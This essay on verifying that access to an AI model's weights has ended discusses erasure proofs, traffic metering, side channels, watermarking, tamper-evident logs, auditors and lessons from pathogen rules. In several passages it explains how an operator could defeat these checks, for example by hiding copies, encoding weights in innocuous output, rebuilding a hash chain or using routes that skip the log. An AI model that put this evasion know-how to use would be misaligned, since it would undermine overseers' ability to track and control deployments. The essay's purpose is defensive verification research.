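A public leak seems much less likely at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico, but outsiders can check very little there. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported in January that OpenAI and Microsoft would put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) announced on 28 August that Venado had moved to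 a classified network and was running the model, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified as o3.

Little seems to be public about whether the deployment has an end date, who holds any decryption keys, or who would confirm that the laboratory had deleted the weights. The classified network presumably has few exits, all closely watched, which helps keep the weights from spreading. But the laboratory would both keep the monitoring records and have to prove deletion, and it might not be allowed to show those records to OpenAI. OpenAI might have to send employees with security clearances to watch the erasure.

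### Proving that a machine is empty

A dishonest operator can program a machine to report an empty disk, so watching an erasure isn't enough. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010), a paper about small sensors, proposes a test that doesn't rely on the machine's report. The checker sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, then makes the device prove that it stored all of it, which would leave no room for anything else.

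A checker could test a device whose whole memory holds eight digits by sending it 5 2 9 0 7 3 8 1 and asking for them back. If the device is secretly using two places for old data, it can store only six of the new digits and has to guess the other two, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. On a real device, keeping 16 bytes of old data would leave 128 bits to guess, and the chance of success would be about 1 in 10^38.

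Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a short digest instead. Calculating the digest requires a key, which is the last piece of random data the checker sends. The device can't start calculating until the key arrives, so it must keep all the earlier data until then. With an ordinary hash, the device could calculate as the data arrived and discard each piece. The device also can't save space by compressing the data, because random data doesn't compress.

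The checker can save more time by testing a random sample of blocks. If old data fills a share *s* of the device and the checker tests *t* blocks, the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*t*. In Perito and Tsudik's example, a sensor has 640 kilobytes of memory in 5,120 blocks, 51 of which hold old data, and the checker tests 512. They give the chance of detection as 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%. Sampling is even more likely to find something as large as a model. A 512-block test would miss a one-terabyte copy on a server with 33 terabytes of memory and disk about once in seven million tries.

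The test has conditions that suit a sensor better than a data centre:

- The checker must know how much memory the device has. An operator who secretly adds a disk can keep the old data there.
- Nobody may have altered the hardware. Perito and Tsudik remark that software alone can't verify a device whose hardware an attacker has changed.
- The device may not get outside help during the test. A server in a data centre could store the random data on its neighbour and retrieve it when needed. Some later designs time each reply to catch this, since a distant helper takes longer to answer.

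Engineers have begun to try the method on AI hardware. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey wants to wipe a whole cluster in minutes without trusting the operator's hardware, but concedes that it may be impossible to wipe a small amount of memory. An early test by the engineering company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model. Keeping disks out of the rack would remove most of that space. There is also little research on ordinary devices. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, nobody had previously compared the software methods in the same experiment, and the researchers who had tested them on real devices hadn't published their code.

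Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since taking the evaluator's 64 chips out of service for a full day would cost about $3,100 at $2 per chip-hour. The bigger problem is knowing which machines to test. Erasure proofs for the firm's eight servers and its backup store would not cover the engineer's laptop, which the nine certificates also left out, or a portable drive that somebody had copied the weights to that morning.

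### What left the building

Routing all data to and from the weights through one logged point avoids a search of every disk, and even a count of the data passing through can rule out a lot. Suppose the evaluator's eight servers sit behind one network link, and a meter on that link counted 40 gigabytes going out between mid-April and 29 May. The model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a full uncompressed copy can't have left that way. The table shows what else the figure rules out.

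| What might have left | Approximate size | Could it fit in 40 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at one byte each | 1,000 GB | No |
| All the weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 500 GB | No |
| All the weights, compressed to 1 bit each | 125 GB | No |
| A distilled model with 32 billion weights, at one byte each | 32 GB | Yes |
| 4 billion tokens of the model's answers, enough to distil R1 | 16 GB | Yes |

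The same 40 gigabytes would prove much less about a smaller model, such as the leaked Mistral model, whose 70 billion weights come to about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

A checker who also wants to rule out distilled models needs a lower limit on outgoing data. The evaluators' scores, charts and notes might fit in one gigabyte, and the developer could set the link to block anything more. A hospital that sends out only text could probably accept a similar limit, but a company that uses a model to generate video could not.

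Inspecting the content of the traffic is less reliable than measuring its volume. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could encode the real weights in harmless-looking output, so a file labelled "test results" might contain part of the model. But relabelling or encrypting the weights doesn't make them much smaller, so a limit on volume still works.

The volume figure is convincing only if the meter covered every exit and started before the weights arrived. A meter on the main network link would miss weights copied to a portable drive, sent over a second link that engineers use for repairs, or leaked through a side channel. Side channels are unintended ways of sending information, such as varying a machine's power use in a pattern that someone outside can read.

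However, a side channel need not be completely closed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that tolerating a small leak makes the defences vastly cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, moving a 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight would take more than three years, and moving the evaluator's larger model would take about 50. Over a 90-day term, that leak would total about 5 gigabytes, too little to copy either model but enough to send out many answers.

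The firm may not want the developer to read its traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps that record hashes of everything entering and leaving a cluster, for later audit. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains how such an audit might work. The operator keeps the data and gives the checker only signed hashes. Later the checker picks a random part of the record, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure environment. It can't substitute harmless data, because the hashes wouldn't match. This would let the developer question a suspicious 30-gigabyte transfer without having read the firm's prompts.

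### Registries and chips that record weights

Records of the weights themselves might also help. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review methods that governments could use to check each other's AI projects. They rate each method's feasibility and estimate how long it would take to design and introduce. Four of the methods are relevant to leftover copies.

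| Method | How it works | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of training records | The data-centre operator keeps saved versions of the weights and everything needed to repeat a training run | High | Under 1 year |
| On-chip weight logging | Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its memory, or a short hash of it, ideally with a signature | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Weights confined to one data centre | Strong security keeps the weights where the developer trained them, or in a few other places | Medium | 1–5 years |
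| Split model | A monitored data centre keeps a small but essential part of the model, so nobody else can run it alone | Medium | 1–5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means that some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks, which they call very optimistic. They have low confidence in most of the ratings. A developer that wants to protect one contract will probably make slower progress.

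The registry gets the best rating but is the least useful for this purpose. It would help an inspector identify the models an operator had trained, including one fine-tuned from the developer's weights. But it depends on the operator's declarations, and an engineer who hides a copy won't register it. It also stores saved versions of the weights, so somebody has to delete those too when the term ends.

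On-chip logging could catch a copy in use. Suppose a chip takes one snapshot a day at an unpredictable time, and the firm secretly runs the old model on it for an hour a day. Over 30 days, the chance that at least one snapshot catches the model is about 72%. If the model runs on eight chips that take their snapshots at independent times, the chance is above 99.99%. But logging can't detect a copy that stays on a disk or runs on a chip without the feature.

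The chips also have to save the right kind of record. A short hash won't match if the engineer has changed the weights even slightly. If the developer asked for full snapshots, a checker could recognise a modified model, but each snapshot would be another copy of part of the weights to delete on 29 May.

Confining the weights to one data centre comes closest to showing that no copy remains, since a checker would then know where every copy was. Scher and Thiergart say this needs very good security and probably continuous monitoring, including protection against insiders working for the country that operates the data centre. They add that preventing chip theft may be fairly easy, but protecting weights requires a much higher level of security. A drive containing the weights is much easier to smuggle out than a server.

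Splitting the model avoids the search for leftover copies by making them less useful. The developer could keep one layer of the model on its own servers and give the evaluator the rest. The developer would then have to do part of the calculation for each answer, and would stop doing so on 29 May. As with a key lease, a file might survive, but nobody could use it. Scher and Thiergart list as a weakness that the evaluator might be able to train a replacement for the missing layer. The evaluator would have had 90 days to collect examples of what the layer does.

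### Marks that identify a leaked copy

A developer can also give each recipient a slightly different copy of the model. If a copy turns up on the internet, the developer can tell from the differences whose it was. Mensch described the leaked Mistral file as watermarked, though it isn't clear whether Mistral used the watermark to identify the customer. If Meta gave every approved researcher the same LLaMA file, it could not have identified the leaker this way.

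In one simple marking method, the developer secretly chooses 10,000 weights and nudges each slightly up or down in a pattern unique to the recipient. To test a suspect copy, the developer compares those weights with the originals and counts how many moved in the expected direction. In a copy without this mark, about 5,000 would match by chance, and the count would rarely fall outside the range 4,850 to 5,150.

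Such a mark can survive a lot of fine-tuning. If further training scrambled the direction of 80% of the chosen weights, the 2,000 unscrambled weights would still match, and about half of the 8,000 scrambled ones would match by chance. The total of about 6,000 is far too high to be a coincidence. Even if training scrambled 95%, about 5,250 would match, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million tests.

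This calculation assumes that nobody tries to remove the mark. Two recipients who compared their copies could see which weights differ and average them out. A single recipient could add random changes until the mark was gone, though the model might get worse. A recipient could also rearrange the model's internal units without changing its answers, and the developer would have to put them back in order before counting. Only testing a particular mark can show how well it survives a determined attempt to remove it.

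A distilled model contains none of the original weights, so it wouldn't carry this mark. The developer could instead train the original model to give odd answers to secret questions. A distilled model might learn these answers, but only if its training included those questions or similar ones. The developer can also test a suspect model for the answers over the internet, without seeing its weights. Fine-tuning could overwrite the odd answers, so the developer would want many secret questions.

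Even a perfect mark shows only whose copy leaked. A thief may have taken it from an honest firm, and the developer would need other evidence to tell which of the twelve people there was responsible. Failing to find a marked copy also doesn't show that none exists. The mark may discourage a firm from publishing the weights, since the published copy could be traced to it, but it does little to discourage private use.

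### What the developer could truthfully claim

The table ranks the methods by how much they would let the developer tell a regulator on 1 June, from most to least.

| Evidence | What the developer could truthfully say | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every exit recorded since before delivery, then an erasure proof on every machine inside | "No full copy remains unless it left by an exit we missed" | A hidden exit; a distilled model small enough to get under the limit |
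| The traffic record alone | "No full copy left over this link" | Copies still inside; a portable drive |
| Erasure proofs alone | "These nine machines held no copy when we tested them" | A copy on any other device |
| Chip logs | "These chips weren't running the model when they took their snapshots" | A copy on a disk or on other chips |
| Certificates of destruction | "A named person says these devices are clean" | A mistake, a lie or a forgotten device |
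| Marks in the weights | "We haven't found a copy with this firm's mark" | Any copy that nobody has published |

Only the combination in the top row supports a claim about copies everywhere, and only if every part holds. For example, a checker might be 95% confident that the traffic record covers every network link, 97% confident that nobody carried out a drive, and 99% confident that the wipe reached every machine inside. If those judgements are independent, the checker can be about 91% confident that no full copy remains. That is good evidence, with about a one in eleven chance of being wrong. Most of the doubt is about whether a copy left the site, so extra money is better spent on searching people at the door than on a more thorough wipe.

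The sceptics are right that nobody can show that no copy remains once weights have been on ordinary office machines, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards a complete list of the ways copies could have left. It is still unclear how well the combination would work for a new delivery, when the developer can prepare the site first.

### A trial with hidden copies

A supervised trial could answer that question, because the organisers can hide copies and count how many the checkers find. Real cases are poor evidence because nobody knows how many copies have gone undiscovered.

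Suppose 80 organisations each receive a stand-in model for 30 days. The model should be open-weight, so that a leak does no harm, and small enough to run on one server with eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $12,000 per organisation, or a little under $1 million in total. At 40 of the sites, the organisers record every exit, starting before delivery, and wipe every machine at the end. At the other 40, the checkers arrive only on the last day.

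In each group, the organisers secretly ask 20 organisations to keep a copy. Some leave it in a backup or on a portable drive, while others compress it or send it out slowly in disguised traffic. Without knowing which sites kept a copy, the checkers examine all 80 and say where they think one remains. The organisers then count the copies the checkers missed and the sites they wrongly flagged.

If the checkers found all 20 copies at the prepared sites, the true rate of missed copies would probably be below about 14%. A larger trial could give a more precise estimate. The most likely result is that they would find most of the copies at the prepared sites and far fewer at the others. Developers would then have good reason to refuse to send valuable weights to an unprepared site. If the checkers missed many copies even at the prepared sites, a developer that couldn't tolerate a leftover copy would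 have to keep the weights on its own systems.

The participants might not try as hard to hide copies as a firm with millions of dollars at stake would. The organisers could offer a prize of, say, $50,000 for every copy the checkers fail to find, and publish how the winners hid their copies.

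## Who checks the logs, and can they be trusted?

In a dispute, a checker doesn't know in advance where hidden copies are, so it has to start from records. The developer keeps the access log, the data-centre operator keeps the job records, and the former user keeps the list of devices that held the weights. Each of them may lose a contract or pay a penalty if its records show that access continued. The checker therefore needs to know whether the keeper has rewritten the records and whether they were complete to begin with. Cryptography is very good at detecting rewritten records, but it is almost no help in finding events that nobody recorded.

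### How a log reveals a deleted entry

In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, and the system sends the latest hash to someone outside the company.

Suppose the developer disabled the key behind the evaluator's overnight script 40 minutes late, and somebody used the key in the meantime. The table replaces the real hash with a calculation that a reader can do by hand. To get each new fingerprint, the reader multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the time of the new entry written as a number, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so its calculation starts from 0.

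| Entry | Event | Sum | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March, 09:00: grant until 17:00 on 29 May | 0 × 7 + 900 = 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 29 May, 17:25: request answered | 900 × 7 + 1725 = 8025 | 025 |
| 3 | 29 May, 17:40: key revoked | 25 × 7 + 1740 = 1915 | 915 |
| 4 | 30 May, 02:00: request refused | 915 × 7 + 200 = 6605 | 605 |

At 02:01 the developer sends the fingerprint 605 to a regulator. In June the developer deletes entry 2, the only evidence that anyone used the model after the term ended. If it changes nothing else, anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will notice the deletion, because entry 3 now follows entry 1 and its fingerprint should be 040, but the log still shows 915.

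A more careful developer would recalculate everything after the gap, changing entry 3 to 040 and entry 4 to 480. The three remaining entries would then agree with each other, and the log would pass any check that used only the log. But the regulator holds 605, so it can still detect the deletion.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model's whole life and links its entries in a chain. Auditors recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. Recalculation alone can't detect whether the log's owner has rebuilt the chain or cut off the newest entries, so a copy held outside the owner's control matters more than the chain. The paper mentions outside time-stamping services as a way to strengthen the log. Outside time-stamping should be compulsory when the log is used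 to prove that access has ended.

Nakrani (2026) reports in *AuditWeave* that his own logging library flagged every altered, reordered, inserted or deleted entry in 2,000 randomised trials, while adding tens of microseconds per event. He acknowledges that hash chains detect such changes by design. The trials show that his code works as intended and that such a log adds little delay, but they don't cover an owner rebuilding the whole chain.

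The three-digit sum is too weak for real use, because the developer could also change the time of the refused request from 02:00 to 03:25 and the shortened log would end in 605 again. With SHA-256, the hash function that Ojewale and colleagues use, finding an altered log that ends in the same value is infeasible.

The developer can also rewrite any log entry not yet covered by a hash it has sent out. If it sent one hash a day, at midnight, it could delete the 17:25 request at 18:00 without leaving a trace. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute for a year adds up to about 17 megabytes, and there is little reason to send fewer.

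A dishonest company might also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to a customer. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 paper by Crosby and Wallach, treats the keeper of the log as completely untrusted. In their design, the keeper publishes its hashes or the recipients compare theirs, so that a second log can be detected. Crosby and Wallach also stress that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", because nobody will discover the tampering if nobody checks the log against the hashes. They assume at least one auditor who can't be corrupted.

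Crosby and Wallach also greatly reduced the data these checks need. In a plain chain of 80 million entries, proving that an entry belongs to the log can take 800 megabytes. Their version hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single top hash remains. To prove that the revocation, entry 3, is in the four-entry log, the developer would show that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the checker would recalculate the top hash. For 80 million entries, the proof takes about 3 kilobytes. The checker sees only the entry in question, which helps when the other entries concern other customers.

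### What even an unaltered log can miss

If the 17:25 request had reached the model by an unlogged route, every hash would match but the log would still be incomplete. Crosby and Wallach warn about insiders who can subvert the logging system. In their design, whoever adds an event gets a signed hash and passes it to the auditors, so the log's keeper can't drop the event later. This works when the user wants a record, but a former customer who still has access because somebody at the developer allows it would not want one.

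Evidence of unlogged use has to come from a source that the log's keeper doesn't control, such as a cloud company's bills or compute accounting. The chip could also produce the log entries. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that protected hardware sign a report of each run and that the operator put the reports in a tamper-evident log. Anyone with a report, the list of approved software and the chipmaker's certificates could then check which model ran, without seeing the model. If a developer's servers worked this way, the developer couldn't invent or alter an entry, but a server outside the scheme would produce no reports.

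A tamper-evident log, like reconciliation, cannot detect key sharing, because hashing does not reveal who used a key. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not who was responsible for them.

### Four possible checkers

| Checker | What it can see | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | In principle everything, including raw logs | Reports to the board, but works for the company | Constant for automated checks; 6–8 weeks for a special review |
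| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | A separate firm, which the company usually chooses and pays | Usually once a year |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the company, though not always of the government | Days to months |
| Foreign government | Whatever a treaty allows, probably no raw logs | Complete, and possibly hostile | Depends on the treaty |

Internal audit is a company department that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that access controls and logging are well suited to internal audit, because auditors can borrow established methods from ordinary computer security. In-house auditors can also read sensitive logs without the data leaving the company. But outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework",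 and an auditor who recently helped build the logging system shouldn't check it. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists.

Speed is a problem for all periodic audits. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, so a forgotten key could work for most of a year before anyone looked. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. If one began on 1 June, three days after the evaluator's term ended, the auditors would report between 13 and 27 July. Automated auditing could compare the access register with the log every night, but somebody would then have to check the comparison software.

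Access to the raw logs matters as much as speed. Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a company has a rule about expired accounts, but not that anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented risk registers and incident policies, yet left known flaws unpatched.

Outside auditors have more credibility but usually see less of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues write that when the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence itself. An auditor that also sells consulting to the company has a financial reason to go easy on it.

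Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body that sets security standards for cloud services, calls for an independent audit at least once a year. It directs auditors to check that the provider logs all API activity and regularly reviews the logs. Its most useful instruction here, written for audits of secure software development, is to obtain a complete list of models and check it against training logs and deployment records before choosing a sample to examine. An auditor of expired access could likewise check the list of grants that ended during the year against contracts and bills.

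Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If 400 grants ended in a year and eight people still had working access, an auditor who examined 25 grants at random would miss all eight about 59% of the time. A program can check all 400 in minutes, so there is no good reason to sample. Some US state laws passed in 2026 require audits of AI developers, but those audits can miss the same failures if they exclude ended grants or allow a small sample.

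Unlike auditors, regulators can compel companies to provide evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and request access to the model and its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, so the Commission could probably ask for access logs. However, the Act doesn't specifically require a developer to prove that a particular grant of access has ended.

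US export officials can also demand the records that exporters must keep, and they visit foreign buyers to check where goods have gone. In China, these visits require the commerce ministry's cooperation. Legal powers help only if officials use them, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department apparently never asked Anthropic when the last request had succeeded.

A foreign government verifying a treaty has the strongest reason to look for cheating but the least access. A rival is unlikely to let it read a log of who used a model on a classified network. However, each side could send the other a hash of its latest log entries every minute. The hashes would reveal nothing about the entries, but an inspector could later ask to see one hour of the log and confirm that nobody had changed it since the hashes were sent. A state that had kept its word could also answer a false accusation with these records,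 because it couldn't have altered them undetected.

The hashes cannot reveal unlogged use, so inspectors would still need their own instruments at the site and permission to visit, which they could lose. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty ran until February 2026.

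### The rules for dangerous pathogens

Laboratories have dealt with expiring access to dangerous material for much longer than AI companies have. In the United States, a laboratory that holds "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus, must register with the government. Each person who works with them needs federal approval, which lasts at most three years (42 CFR part 73, eCFR, as of August 2026).

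The rules count people as having access if they can get hold of the agent, even if they never do. By that standard, all 45 credentials the analyst disabled in the reconciliation example were failures, including those nobody had used.

When a laboratory ends somebody's access, a named employee called the Responsible Official must immediately tell one of two federal agencies and explain why. If the person was also approved to work at another laboratory, the official must tell that laboratory too. Under a similar duty, the evaluator's firm would have had to tell the developer at once about the engineer who resigned on 20 April. If the government revokes the laboratory's own registration, the laboratory must stop all use, secure the material and follow disposal instructions, even if it appeals.

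A laboratory must record the name of everyone who enters an area with select agents, any escort, and the date and time of entry. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the same items. Neither list includes the time of exit. Smallpox laboratories have stricter rules, since anyone who works there after hours must notify security staff when they enter and leave.

The US rules for nuclear material, which FindLaw reproduces, require a log of both entry and exit times for the most sensitive areas. A rule for AI models should likewise require a log of when each session starts and ends. A log of start times alone would show that the evaluator's engineer logged in at 16:30 on 29 May, but not whether the session ended at 17:00 or at 04:30 the next morning.

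Laboratories must keep all these records for three years, in a system that lets somebody verify that they are authentic. Three years is probably long enough for most models, since open models will usually have matched them by then. But the period ought to start when access ends. If it started when the laboratory created the record, the laboratory could discard the records for a three-year approval when the approval expired. The nuclear rules avoid this for the list of authorised people, which a site must keep for as long as it holds the material and for three years afterwards.

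Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program may visit laboratories without notice and copy any relevant record. The program's *Inspection Checklist for Records* lists the rules with a box to tick for each. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Commission no comparable power to make surprise inspections of general-purpose models. Without the prospect of a surprise inspection, a company that has a month to answer a letter can tidy up its records first instead of keeping them current, as a laboratory must.

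Pathogens, like model weights, can multiply. Somebody can take a few bacteria from a vial and grow more, so counting the vials would not reveal the theft. The rules require laboratories to record the current quantity of each toxin, which doesn't reproduce. For living agents in long-term storage, the rules rely more on records of where each one is, who removes it and when it is returned. A developer could similarly log every program and person that reads the weights file.

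The stocktaking carries over less well to model weights. When a lead researcher leaves, the laboratory must check the complete inventory of the agents that researcher controlled in long-term storage, and a missing vial is good evidence that something is wrong. A complete inventory of weights does not show whether someone has made extra copies, and making a copy takes minutes and no laboratory skill.

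### Customers who want nothing kept

Detailed logs also conflict with confidentiality, which forced the leading developers to change their plans in 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that some of it involves stolen customer credentials. A system that checked each conversation separately and then discarded it would miss the pattern. But banks, hospitals and law firms often aren't allowed to leave such records with a supplier. Many of them wanted zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and answers but doesn't store them.

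On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in stages from the autumn. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends any warning to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't have to read anything. The customer then has to find people to deal with the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. OpenAI had announced a rival system, Private Safety Processing, in August. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs.

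Anthropic's compromise works well when somebody else is abusing an honest customer's access. A bank that is warned about a former contractor's key, for example, will want to disable it. But if the customer itself was supposed to lose access, the compromise works badly because that customer holds the evidence. According to The Stack, customers store the data under their own retention policies, so a company whose access had ended might lawfully delete the records before a regulator asked for them. Anthropic's original policy also had a short limit, and a regulator who asked on 1 July for a conversation from 29 May would have been three days too late.

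The credentials and time of each request are enough to check whether access ended on time. A developer could therefore log only those, the model version, the outcome and a hash of the request's text, while the customer kept the text itself. In a dispute, the customer could produce a conversation and the checker could use the hash to confirm that it was the original. The software that Ojewale and colleagues wrote already logs hashes of requests and answers and can leave out the text. At 100 bytes per request, a customer that sends a million requests a day would add about 36 gigabytes to the logs each year.

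A hash can still leak a secret that is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a hospital asked "Does Mr Smith have cancer?" can hash that sentence and look for a match in the log. The customer's software should therefore add a random number to each text before hashing it, and the customer should keep that number private. The log's keeper must also delete old entries eventually. Crosby and Wallach show how the keeper can do this under an agreed rule, such as deleting everything older than three years, and prove that it deleted nothing else.

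### Testing whether a provider's own logs are enough

Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how auditors and regulators use audit trails in practice. For checking that access has ended, the most useful study would include people who try to evade or falsify the logs.

An outside body can run a simple test of whether the log is complete without help from the developer's staff. It opens ordinary accounts, sends 1,000 requests at secret times, and later asks the developer to prove that each one is in the log. If the developer's system failed to log even 1% of requests at random, the body would almost certainly notice. However, the test would not detect a developer that hid only one favoured customer's requests.

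To detect that, the body would need testers inside the company. Suppose three developers agree to send out a hash every minute for six months. Testers with administrators' rights secretly delete 40 log entries, use the model 40 times by routes that skip the log, and use a colleague's key 20 times. The auditors first try to find these actions using only the logs and hashes, then try again with bills and chip records from the cloud companies as well.

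They should find nearly all the deletions in the first round, unless a tester deleted an entry before the next hash went out. They would probably find few of the borrowed keys in either round. The 40 unlogged uses are the most important test, because the logs and hashes contain no trace of them. Whether they could find these in the second round would depend on how much computing the uses took. If the meters on a group of 64 chips are accurate to 1%, they couldn't distinguish anything below about 15 chip-hours a day from measurement error. They could detect a script that ran all night on eight chips, but not a few dozen questions.

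A regulator could reasonably accept a developer's logs together with the cloud company's records if the auditors found most of the larger unlogged uses. Otherwise, someone other than the developer would have to run the gateway that logs each request, or the chips would have to sign the log entries. The developers should publish what the auditors missed as well as what they found, and how many of the testers' actions their own internal auditors noticed.
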